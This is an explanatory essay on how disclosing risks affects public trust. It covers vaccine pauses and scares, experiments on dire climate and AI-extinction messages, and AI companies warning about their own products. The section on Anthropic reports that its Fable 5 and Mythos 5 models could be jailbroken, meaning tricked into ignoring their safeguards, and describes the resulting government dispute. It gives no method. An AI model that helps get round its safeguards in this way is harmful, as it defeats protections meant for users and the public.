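Disclosure badly damaged confidence in Johnson & Johnson's vaccine but not in the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, so whether the pause looks like a success depends on which vaccine is measured. Most people seem to have treated the problem as a fault in one product, and they had two alternatives that used a different technology.

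Mishra and Dexter asked people how the pause had changed their views, so participants had to guess what they would have thought without it. Respondents who already disliked the vaccine may have used the question to express that dislike, much as Nevadans may have done when pollsters asked about the nuclear adverts. A survey that measured confidence before and after the pause would avoid this problem, but its results would also reflect any other news that week. By late April, many of the Americans keenest on vaccination had already had an injection, so a survey of unvaccinated people would contain a higher share of doubters than one of the whole population.

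The CDC's wording also led many people to overestimate how common the clots were. Its page mentioned "a small number of reports" without saying how many. When Mishra and Dexter asked people to guess the number, 69 per cent of the neutral or negative group and 47 per cent of the general group guessed 100 or more, at least ten times the actual number. Similar proportions, 65 and 45 per cent, guessed that at least ten people had died. The agency disclosed the problem promptly, but stating the number of cases would have been more open and more reassuring.

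The pause lasted ten days. Government advisers compared the hospital admissions and deaths the vaccine could prevent over the next six months with the clotting cases it would probably cause. *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* reports their comparison. Mishra and Dexter's survey ended when the pause did, so it cannot show whether worries about one vaccine later spread to the others.

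### Dengvaxia in the Philippines

Worries did spread after a disclosure in the Philippines. In April 2016 the country's health department began giving schoolchildren Dengvaxia, the first licensed vaccine against dengue, a mosquito-borne disease. On 29 November 2017 the manufacturer, Sanofi, announced that the vaccine could increase the risk of severe dengue in people who had never had the disease. In a child who has never been infected, the vaccine seems to act like a first infection, and a second dengue infection is often worse than the first.

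By the time the government suspended the programme, more than 830,000 children had received at least one dose, according to *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees*. Trial data suggested that 80 to 85 per cent of children in the targeted areas had already had dengue, and the vaccine gave those children some protection. The warning therefore applied to perhaps 125,000 to 165,000 of the vaccinated children, but most parents could not know whether their child was one of them.

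Parents also couldn't tell whether the vaccine had caused a particular illness, because Dengvaxia gives only partial protection and some vaccinated children would have caught severe dengue anyway. The public and the news media still widely blamed the vaccine for illnesses and deaths among vaccinated children. American officials had faced the same problem in 1976, but the Philippine case was harder to explain because the vaccine could make dengue worse for some children.

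Politics made calm explanation less likely. The vaccination programme had begun under President Benigno Aquino, a few weeks before an election, and Rodrigo Duterte was president when Sanofi made its announcement. The Public Attorney's Office, a government agency that provides free legal help, publicly blamed the vaccine for children's deaths. The Communication Initiative's *Vaccines and the Social Amplification of Risk*, a summary of a paper by Heidi Larson and colleagues, contrasts this case with scares over Ebola and human papillomavirus vaccines. In those, governments and local politicians reacted to public concern, whereas in the Philippines a national leader used it to pursue a political agenda.

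The Vaccine Confidence Project, which Larson leads, had surveyed Filipinos in 2015, so she had unusually good evidence of what happened to confidence. Larson, Hartigan-Go and de Figueiredo repeated the questions in 2018. Their paper *Vaccine confidence plummets in the Philippines following dengue vaccine scare* (2019) reports these shares of people who strongly agreed with each statement.

| Statement | 2015 | 2018 |
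| --- | --- | --- |
| Vaccines are important | 93% | 32% |
| Vaccines are safe | 82% | 21% |
| Vaccines are effective | 82% | 22% |

The questions were about vaccines in general, so the loss of confidence extended well beyond dengue. This does not mean that most Filipinos had come to reject vaccines, because the fall includes people who moved from strong to mild agreement. But vaccination rates dropped too, and *Medical knowledge, political tension, and social relevance*, a study of Philippine television coverage, says this helped measles and polio spread again. *Scared, powerless, insulted and embarrassed*, a study of parents and other carers in one province, reports that parents' trust in the government also declined.

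Sanofi's announcement probably does not explain the whole fall. *Mapping global trends in vaccine confidence and investigating barriers to vaccine uptake*, which covers 149 countries, found that confidence also dropped steeply in Indonesia between 2015 and 2018. Confidence in the Philippines later rose, though not to its 2015 level. A speaker quoted in *Proceedings of the second annual dengue endgame summit* said that lingering fear of Dengvaxia had reduced Covid-19 vaccination in several countries in South-East Asia. That is plausible for the Philippines, but the effect is hard to separate from people's other reasons for refusing those vaccines.

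Opponents of open warnings can reasonably point to this case, because a true statement about a limited danger preceded a collapse in confidence and outbreaks of other diseases. But silence was hardly an alternative, since the government would have gone on vaccinating children who had never had dengue, and doctors might have discovered the danger later without Sanofi's help. Sanofi also issued its warning 19 months after the school programme began, so parents, like British shoppers with beef, learned of the risk only when they could no longer refuse it. By contrast, American agencies paused the use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six cases, and most people who wanted protection could still get another vaccine.

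These differences are a more likely explanation for the contrast than the wording of the two announcements, although no one has compared the two countries with the same survey. If the explanation is right, early disclosure limits the damage partly because it leaves people with a choice. An experiment with written messages cannot test that, because no participant has already given the vaccine to their child.

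### Official doubt about autism

On 19 November 2025 the CDC changed its website, which had previously said that there was no link between vaccines and autism. The new text, quoted by Nautilus, described "vaccines do not cause autism" as an unsupported claim, on the grounds that studies had not ruled out a link. A large body of research has found no link. According to *Words matter*, a news report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, the agency made the change at the behest of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, a longtime campaigner against vaccines.

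Robert Böhm, a psychologist at the University of Vienna, and colleagues tested the new wording in *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026). They divided 2,989 American adults into three groups, who read the old text, the new text or neither. People who read the new text thought vaccines were riskier and were less willing to get vaccinated. They also trusted the CDC less and were more inclined towards conspiracy theories. The effects were similar whichever party people supported.

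In this study, admitting doubt reduced trust in the authorities, whereas unwelcome information increased it in Petersen's experiments. Lau Lilleholt Harpviken, one of Böhm's co-authors, says in the University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) that the study is not an argument against openness. He recommends that authorities express only as much uncertainty as the evidence supports.

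That is good advice, but it may not explain the result, because many readers could not have known whether the doubt was justified. The CDC's new text also made an accusation: "Studies supporting a link have been ignored by health authorities." Anyone who believed this had reason to trust health authorities, including the CDC, less. Because the experiment did not test the accusation and the doubt separately, it shows that an official text can lower trust in the body that issues it, but not that admitting uncertainty was the cause.

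Trust in the CDC was falling outside the experiment as well. A poll of about 2,200 adults in March 2026, reported by Scientific American, found that the share who trusted the agency's recommendations fell in a year from 92 to 34 per cent among Democrats and from 77 to 47 per cent among independents. Among Republicans it rose from 63 to 67 per cent. Trust in state health agencies fell much less, from 80 to 66 per cent, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

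The wording about autism cannot explain this split, because in the experiment it affected supporters of both parties about equally. Kennedy had changed much else about vaccine policy, and Americans were presumably judging the people in charge as well as the statements on the website. When an institution's leadership is a partisan issue, any single message is likely to have a small effect on trust by comparison.

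### Do corrections backfire?

For several years, many health officials had another reason to be careful about what they said, because they thought correcting a false belief could strengthen it. The idea came largely from a 2010 study by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, in which a correction made some American conservatives more likely to believe that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion.

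Nyhan, Reifler and two colleagues then tested messages about the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine on 1,759 American parents, in *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion* (2014). They randomly assigned each parent to a control group or one of four messages. One message explained that there was no evidence that MMR causes autism, and another described the dangers of the three diseases. A third showed pictures of sick children, and the fourth told a mother's story of a baby who nearly died of measles.

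None of the messages made parents more likely to say they would vaccinate a future child. The correction about autism reduced belief in a link with vaccines. But among parents with the least favourable views of vaccines, 45 per cent said they were very likely to vaccinate after reading the correction, compared with 70 per cent in the control group. The pictures of sick children increased belief that vaccines cause autism, and the story about the baby increased belief in serious side effects.

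The pictures and the story described a worst case, but the threat to the child came from the disease, which the vaccine could prevent. Fear of the disease seems to have made some parents more worried about the vaccine. That would be a serious problem for anyone who uses a frightening scenario to promote a precaution. But the trial compared four messages on several outcomes and analyzed parents with different attitudes separately, and with so many comparisons some surprising differences will appear by chance.

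Later studies rarely found the backfire effect. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter describe five experiments in which more than 10,100 people read corrections on 52 political issues. They chose issues on which people might resist the facts, but none of the corrections reliably backfired.

In *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (2020), Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer reviewed the evidence that corrections can strengthen false beliefs, and attributed some of these apparent backfire effects to unreliable measurement. Suppose a parent rates their belief in a false claim at 5 out of 10 on Monday and 6 on Tuesday, without really changing their mind. A correction given between the two ratings would seem to have backfired. Questions that produce inconsistent answers will create more of these apparent effects. In a later experiment, Swire-Thompson and colleagues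 found that backfire effects were more common on less reliable questions.

Nyhan accepted the main point in a 2021 article, *Why the backfire effect does not explain the durability of political misperceptions*. He wrote that other researchers and the press had overstated how widely the original finding applied, and that corrections usually make beliefs somewhat more accurate. But the improvement often fades or gives way to what politicians and the media keep saying. The Philippine dengue scare fits that explanation better than a backfire effect, because powerful people kept repeating that the vaccine was killing children.

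Kerr and colleagues looked for an early sign of backfire by asking people whether a text had made them angry or mentally argue against it. Balanced and persuasive texts did not differ overall in either reaction. People with unfavourable views of the subject argued less with the balanced version, and those who disliked vaccines were also less angry. Pressure to agree may therefore provoke some resistance among sceptics, even if it seldom reverses their beliefs.

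Parents in the 2014 trial accepted that MMR does not cause autism, yet as a group they were no more willing to use it. That gap between belief and behaviour is the part of the trial that has held up best. Petersen's participants became more cautious in their intentions after reading about a vaccine's bad features. This was not a backfire effect in the psychologists' sense, because they had believed the message, and many people would call their caution sensible. Whether a health authority counts the result as a failure depends on whether it wanted to inform people or to get them vaccinated.

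## Experiments on dire messages about climate and AI

People who hear bad news about a vaccine can decline it, but nobody can opt out of a warming climate or an AI disaster. People who warn about these dangers seek a less direct response, usually support for a law or a change in how people live. Researchers have been testing dire messages about climate change for about 15 years, while tests of extinction warnings about AI are newer and far fewer.

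### Do dire messages make people disbelieve?

The best-known evidence that dire climate messages backfire comes from *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer. They argued that forecasts of catastrophe threaten people's belief that the world is just, orderly and stable, and that some people protect this belief by doubting the forecasts.

In one experiment, 97 Berkeley students read a news article about global warming that ended either with apocalyptic consequences or with possible solutions, such as technology to cut emissions. Students who read about solutions were more open to believing in global warming and had more faith in science, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Global warming warnings can backfire*. Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* describes the other experiment, in which 45 participants unscrambled sentences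 meant to strengthen or weaken their belief in a just world, such as "Somehow justice will always prevail" or "Often, justice will not prevail", and then answered questions about climate change.

Feinberg and Willer found that a dire message without a solution increased scepticism about global warming, but only among people who strongly believed in a just world. In the same group, a dire message with a solution reduced scepticism. Willer therefore advised presenting solutions rather than avoiding the subject.

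Ten years later, Feinberg and Willer agreed that the finding needed checking. Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021) wrote in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* that the original experiments were too small to reliably detect an effect of realistic size. They proposed replications with 6,860 people.

If a message shifts opinion by 4 points on a 100-point scale, and the standard deviation of people's answers is 25 points, a rough calculation suggests that an experiment needs about 600 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the shift. The Berkeley experiment had about 49 in each.

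A short climate message can be expected to shift attitudes by about 4 percentage points at most. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes, by between 1 and 4 percentage points. In five earlier replication studies, the same team, which included Feinberg and Willer, had found only limited evidence that three highly cited strategies worked.

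A much larger experiment found no general backfire either. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One message, meant to provoke negative emotions, told readers who worried mainly about melting glaciers and rising seas that they were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible" (text reproduced by Resilience). On average, none of the 11 reduced belief in climate change or support for climate policy. These averages could mask a backfire in a minority, so Feinberg and Willer may still be right about people with a strong belief in a just world, but their result doesn't justify expecting most people to react that way.

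### How AI warnings change perceived risk

Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes early tests of AI warnings in ten surveys, each of 50 American or Dutch people. A group that campaigns to reduce existential risks ran the surveys. After participants read an article or watched a video, such as one of Elon Musk warning about AI, their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. The surveys had no control group, and people asked the same question before and after a frightening video can guess which answer the researchers hope for.

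A survey at Harvard University in March 2026 had the same weakness. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk there based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counterarguments to Soares for about 35 minutes. Kestin and Soares (2026) report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that the median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent among the 89 people who answered the survey both before and after the event.

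That overstates the change. Respondents chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each range as its value. The median rose from the 40–60 per cent range to the next one, which can happen when only a few people near the middle change their answers. Fifty-four people chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and six a lower one. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

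The audience had also chosen to spend an evening on the subject. Before the talk, 93 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll. The most useful result is that nine of the 15 people who knew little about the arguments beforehand raised their estimates, and none lowered theirs. Among ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them, but that is too few people to show that expertise protects against alarm.

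### Do extinction warnings crowd out present harms?

Some critics accept that extinction warnings can raise perceived risk, and object to them for that reason. They think talk of a future catastrophe takes attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation, a claim known as the distraction hypothesis. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday", and replies that people can care about both kinds of risk.

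In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first and third took place in the United States, and the second was split equally between the United States and Britain. Participants either saw five headlines with short introductions, all about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the material would differ between groups in topic but not in style.

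The table gives the estimated effects of the existential headlines. Participants rated what AI could cause on a scale of 1 to 5, and impact and likelihood on scales of 1 to 10.

| Rating | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI could cause existential harms | +0.28 | not reported | +0.25 |
| AI could cause immediate harms | +0.18 | not reported | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harms | not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |
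| Likelihood of immediate harms | not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, so they adjusted their results for the greater chance of a false positive. After this adjustment, only the two effects on existential harms and the February effect on immediate harms remained statistically significant. The one sign of distraction was the drop of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate harms, which narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger June experiment. In June, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had seen.

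This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make individuals care less about bias or misinformation. But participants could rate both dangers highly, while a minister with limited time has to choose which to address. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank outcomes, which would force a choice, but their published test of distraction relies on the ratings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the result does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

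The money and publicity that extinction warnings attract are not enough to show that institutions have been distracted. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge of investment in AI, and that this surge then led to more concern about extinction. It accepts that warnings could distract people if they are very abstract, deal only with systems that don't yet exist and explicitly play down current harms. Speakers can easily avoid playing down current harms. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes likewise claims only that discussing long-term risks does not automatically reduce concern about present ones.

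### Sharing a message and acting on it

In the 63-country experiment, the gloomy message had its largest effect on sharing. People who read it were 12.1 per cent more willing than the control group to post climate information on social media. The largest effects of any message were 2.3 per cent on belief and 2.6 per cent on policy support.

In the study by Vlasceanu and colleagues, alarm made people more willing to share a practical tip about cutting emissions by eating less meat and dairy. One might have expected gloom to produce more gloom, because Jagiello and Hills had found that people's messages about nuclear energy grew more negative as they passed along a chain.

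The gloomy message did not make participants work harder on a task that funded trees. They could search pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and the researchers paid for one real tree per completed page, up to eight. None of the 11 interventions led to more trees than the control condition, and the gloomy message was one of four that seemed to lead to fewer.

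The drop in tree planting may have had little to do with gloom. The interventions that reduced planting also took the longest, and people who have spent several minutes on a survey may not want to spend more on a tedious task. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time taken, some interventions still reduced planting, while five others appeared to increase it. Voelkel and colleagues asked for donations instead, and none of their ten messages increased them. A single message seems able to change what people say and share, but not how much time or money they will give.

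For AI, there is much less controlled evidence on policy. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants about AI regulation and invited some to sign a petition, but their article focuses on perceived risk and reports no results for either. At Harvard, the share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 per cent. People can agree with that statement without supporting any particular law, and because there was no control group, some of the rise may reflect politeness to the speaker.

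### The case for concrete harms

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) believe that AI could cause human extinction but advise campaigners not to lead with that risk. They say that people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They report that around 60 per cent of people had told pollsters they were concerned about losing control of AI, yet years of prominent warnings had not produced a mass movement.

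Trippenbach and colleagues would start with jobs and children instead. Internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when they rose after news coverage of suicides linked to chatbots. The researchers hope that laws passed in response to such harms would require safety tests, independent audits and legal liability, which could also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They admit that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots.

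To test their advice, they showed 1,063 Americans 15 sets of four messages and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. The 18 messages covered six themes, with three messages on each. Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk ranked last. Existential risk was last or second-last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth.

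This method ranks messages but does not show whether any of them work. One would come first even if none of the 18 would persuade someone to sign a petition. With only three messages on each theme, a single badly chosen one can also pull down the average. In the mental health theme, a line about an AI therapist did so poorly that removing it raised the average to zero. Focus groups pointed to another difficulty with the winning theme, jobs. People cared a great deal about jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility, not a political matter.

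The psychological part of the argument does not fit the experiments on AI very well. Trippenbach and colleagues expect most people to dismiss a stark extinction message after it catches their attention. But people who read Hoes and Gilardi's headlines became more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, and only six of the 89 people at Harvard lowered their estimates. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI.

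The claim that alarm doesn't necessarily lead to action has better support, since the gloomy climate message increased sharing but not effort. But making the danger feel nearer did no better. In the 63-country experiment, the intervention that did this for climate change raised belief the most, yet it too seemed to reduce tree planting. The best reason to lead with concrete harms is that more people already think them likely.

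The strategy could also damage trust, which Trippenbach and colleagues did not measure. A campaigner who mainly fears extinction but talks about jobs because jobs score better may look manipulative once listeners learn the reason. Nevada's newspapers used the nuclear industry's leaked campaign plan against it in this way. The comparison is inexact because Trippenbach and colleagues published their reasoning, and a campaigner can sincerely worry about both jobs and extinction.

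### Trust in the person who warns

The climate experiment most relevant to a speaker's reputation tested ways for scientists to present a worst case. In *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (2019), Lauren Howe and colleagues gave 1,174 American adults a forecast of sea level rise. Some read only the most likely figure, about four feet over the next century. Others also read a worst case of seven feet, or both that worst case and a best case of one foot.

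Giving people the best and worst cases of a climate prediction along with the most likely figure raised the share with high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points, according to Stanford News' *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019). Giving the worst case without the best one did not increase trust. Half of the participants then read that storm surges could make the effects worse in unpredictable ways. This eliminated the gain and left the share with high trust 4.9 points below the share among people who had read only the most likely figure.

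Van der Bles and colleagues similarly found that a numerical range did little harm to trust, while a vague caveat could reduce it. Howe's results are less encouraging for people who warn about AI, because most extinction warnings give only the worst case, which did not increase trust in the scientists. Adding a best case would be harder than it is for sea levels, because extinction either happens or doesn't. The speaker could give a range of probabilities instead, but a very wide one might sound more like the remark about storm surges than like "one to seven feet".

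Stronger language may also have a small downside. Grist reports that Feldman and Hart (2021) showed more than 2,300 people short news posts that used the term "climate change", "climate crisis" or "climate emergency". The choice of term did not affect fear, hope, support for policy or plans to take political action. But "emergency" made the news seem slightly less credible, according to Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle* (2021).

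A call for action could also reduce trust in a speaker. *Preregistration* (2026), the plan for a large American experiment, cites a study in which people trusted climate scientists less after reading that individuals or governments needed to change their behavior. Extinction warnings often include such a call. The planned experiment will compare 20 ways of raising trust in climate scientists and will measure their perceived competence, integrity, benevolence and openness separately. In one text, an oceanographer describes the harm climate change does and expresses a wish to prevent it. The researchers had collected no data when they published the plan in April.

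Experiments on trust and AI have mostly measured trust in the technology. *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) gave 1,491 American adults short news texts about either AI or other science and asked whether they trusted each advance. The last column shows how much lower trust was for the AI text, in standard deviations.

| Subject | AI text | Other text | Difference |
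| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language | What GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can do | How babies learn language through rhythm | −0.75 |
| Medicine | Software that detects cervical cancer | An mRNA treatment for ovarian cancer | −0.23 |
| Dating | Romantic chatbots | Brain chemicals involved in love | −1.22 |

The largest gaps come from uneven comparisons. A romantic chatbot is a product that might exploit its users, while a finding about brain chemicals requires nothing from anyone. The gap is smallest between the two medical texts, which are the most alike. Fear accounted for only about 7 to 16 per cent of each gap in Nikolova and Angrisani's analysis. The texts were ordinary news rather than warnings, so the study mainly suggests that people already trust AI less than some other kinds of science.

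Warnings about a product's everyday faults can reduce trust in it. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested notices about the risks of using chatbots for health information. Average trust in the chatbots was 2.73 among the 384 people who saw a notice and 3.13 among the 116 who did not. The notices did not significantly change people's confidence in deciding when to rely on a chatbot. The study did not measure whether the notices improved people's opinion of whoever wrote them.

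No experiment published by December 2026 appears to have varied who gives an extinction warning and then measured trust in that speaker. Researchers would need to attribute the same warning to different speakers, such as the head of an AI company, an academic with no financial stake and a campaigner. They would also need control groups to read a neutral statement from each speaker, because people already trust academics and executives to different degrees.

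Suppose that 60 per cent of readers trust the academic after either text, while 25 per cent trust the executive after the neutral text and 35 per cent after the warning. The warning would then have raised trust in the executive by 10 points and left trust in the academic unchanged. Someone who compared only the two warnings would miss this and conclude that executives should leave warnings to academics. If researchers asked about honesty and competence separately, they could also find out whether the warning had raised one and lowered the other.

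## AI companies that warn about their own products

Nobody has run an experiment on what a company gains or loses by warning about its own product, so the evidence comes mostly from events and polls. Much of it concerns Anthropic, the American company that makes the chatbot Claude.

### One sentence in 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of three companies building the most advanced AI systems: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, also signed.

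The sentence gave no probability, date or cause, so people with very different views could sign it, but outsiders had nothing to check later. It also did not commit anyone to any action. The biologists who warned about recombinant DNA in 1974 had stopped some of their own experiments, whereas the AI companies went on building larger models.

In November 2025 Amodei explained on the American television programme *60 Minutes* why he kept talking about the dangers of AI. He said an AI company that stayed quiet could end up like the tobacco and opioid companies, which knew their products were dangerous and did not say so.

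The comparison with tobacco companies works best for things only the company knows, such as the results of its own safety tests. It is weaker for extinction risk, because the tobacco companies hid evidence about people who were already dying, while an AI company that said nothing about extinction would be withholding a forecast. Warnings can also protect the seller as well as the customer. Cigarette makers kept selling after warnings appeared on the packets, and later cited those warnings in court against smokers who sued them.

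In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) complained that when worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, some of the least sensible people warning about it became the most prominent. They used language that sounded like religion or science fiction and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thought this made a backlash inevitable.

### Nineteen days in June

Anthropic's own warnings soon became part of a dispute with the US government. In April 2026 the company announced a model called Mythos but gave only a few partners access, saying it was too dangerous to release to the public because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic later released a related model, Fable 5, to the public with safeguards meant to block such uses.

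On Thursday 11 June Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, telephoned the Treasury secretary to say that people could jailbreak Anthropic's Fable 5 and its more capable counterpart, Mythos 5, meaning trick them into ignoring their safeguards. The next day the government banned all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model. The company could not comply without switching both models off for everybody, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

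TechCrunch reported that month that Anthropic's safety warnings may have backfired with the government. The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI* called the situation a crisis of the company's own making. Officials gave a different reason for the export controls. ANI's *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026) quotes David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, as saying that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak. Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that a senior official told Fox Business the company's "recklessness" had damaged the government's trust.

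Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any special technique. If that is right, the danger alone doesn't explain why the government acted only against Anthropic. The company's warnings are one possible explanation, since Axios' *"They screwed us": Personality clashes sent Anthropic's models offline* (2026) says they had spooked the administration and the public. But Anthropic had fought with the Pentagon earlier in the year, and by one account it first told officials that Amazon's report was not a real issue. A source close to the company denied that it had refused to help. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) raised the possibility of retaliation and quoted a journalist who thought White House allies were treating the matter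 as a culture war.

The warnings therefore probably made officials more nervous, but they were not the immediate cause of the order. EFF, a digital rights group, said that Anthropic had contributed to public anxiety and that regulators should have seen through the hype.

One of Anthropic's admissions counted against it. When the company released Fable 5, it said that perfect protection from jailbreaks was probably impossible and that someone would eventually find a way around the safeguards. An administration official later complained to Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Some Cambridge residents had likewise held the biologists' caution against them.

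The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

Whether the warnings backfired depends on what Anthropic wanted from them. It lost the use of its best products for nearly three weeks, but it had also been asking for the government to have the power to block unsafe models. It objected that officials had used that power without a fair and open process. In August, Amodei said he strongly supported the government's reported plan to test the most advanced models before release.

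### "A crisis of trust"

The dispute over public opinion peaked in August. On 14 August the investor Gavin Baker said on the technology podcast *All-In* that people he trusted had heard Amodei say Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. An Anthropic researcher called the claim completely false. Baker then wrote a long post arguing that the larger problem was how Amodei talked about AI.

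Baker accepted that Amodei was sincere and that AI carried risks. But he argued that the warnings had not produced the regulation Amodei wanted and had greatly helped campaigns to ban data centres. He expected those campaigns to use clips of Amodei in their adverts. In the post, quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Says He's Not an AI Pessimist* (2026), Baker urged Amodei to be "a more positive advocate for his own industry".

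Amodei replied that he discussed risks and benefits about equally, and had written a major essay on each. He agreed that the public disliked AI, but said the cause was "fundamentally a crisis of trust". In his view, ordinary people distrust companies, governments and the technology industry, and suspect them of always "cooking up some new way to screw them over". Fortune (2026) reports that he said no "glitzy marketing campaign" would win people back, and that AI companies would have to cure cancer rather than promise to. *达里奥称Anthropic可能成为全球唯一公司，马斯克回应* (瓦砾村夫, 2026), a Chinese report that translates both men's posts, says he added that honesty about risk does no more harm to public trust than ignoring the risk, and may do some good.

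Baker thanked him, but thought that an even balance of risk and benefit was still too much risk, given human psychology. Research on bad news, including Jagiello and Hills's message chains, supports Baker on this. Amodei himself complained that social media clips of his interviews usually showed the gloomy parts, because those attract clicks.

Baker's claim about data centres has less support. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, compared with $156 billion in the whole of 2025. But the campaigner it quotes said people objected to the centres' water use, higher electricity bills and the loss of farmland. People could have those complaints without having heard warnings about human extinction, although a general dislike of AI could make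 them less willing to accept a data centre nearby.

Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, sided with Baker, using airlines to argue that a company which keeps mentioning safety reminds customers of danger. By the 1930s airlines had unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flights, open water or maintenance work in their adverts, because any of these might make readers think of a crash. Pan Am broke with this practice in the 1980s, when it advertised its security during a wave of hijackings and bomb threats. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed one of its aircraft over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people.

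But Pan Am was promising safety, which makes it closer to the British ministers who said beef was safe than to a company warning about its own product. An airline can also leave crashes out of its adverts because passengers can learn about them from public investigations and long accident records. If AI companies stopped mentioning the dangers of their most advanced models, outsiders would have much less information about those dangers. The comparison is therefore more useful for deciding how to advertise AI subscriptions than for deciding what to tell a government.

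### Whom Americans trusted

By summer 2026, several surveys had measured American opinion of AI and the people who make it. Anthropic paid for the largest, which questioned 51,993 people and weighted the answers to match the population. A Chinese news report on the results, 凤凰网's *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026), gives the share who trusted each of several groups to decide how AI is developed and used.

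| Group | Trusted by |
| --- | --- |
| Independent experts | 43% |
| Federal government | 20% |
| International bodies | 20% |
| State and local government | 19% |
| AI companies | 15% |

These figures fit Amodei's diagnosis fairly well, because people trusted governments almost as little as they trusted AI companies. But the survey question was about who should make decisions, so it measures legitimacy more than trust in what a company says. Someone who takes Amodei's warnings seriously might have more reason than most to want someone other than AI companies in charge. In all, 71 per cent wanted the government to regulate AI.

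In the CNBC and Generation Lab survey of 18- to 34-year-olds, more than three in four did not trust Amodei to act responsibly with AI, compared with about 70 per cent who did not trust Altman or Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. If warnings earned a speaker much trust, Amodei should have done better than Zuckerberg, who is far more optimistic about AI in public.

The News International's report does not say whether respondents could answer "don't know". This matters more for Amodei than for Zuckerberg, who has been famous for two decades. If half of the respondents said they distrusted Amodei only because they had never heard of him, and the other half were evenly divided, the total would show 75 per cent distrusting him. The survey provides no evidence that warnings had made Amodei popular with young people, but it can't show that they had made him unpopular either. The report on Anthropic's own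 survey also does not say whether people could decline to choose.

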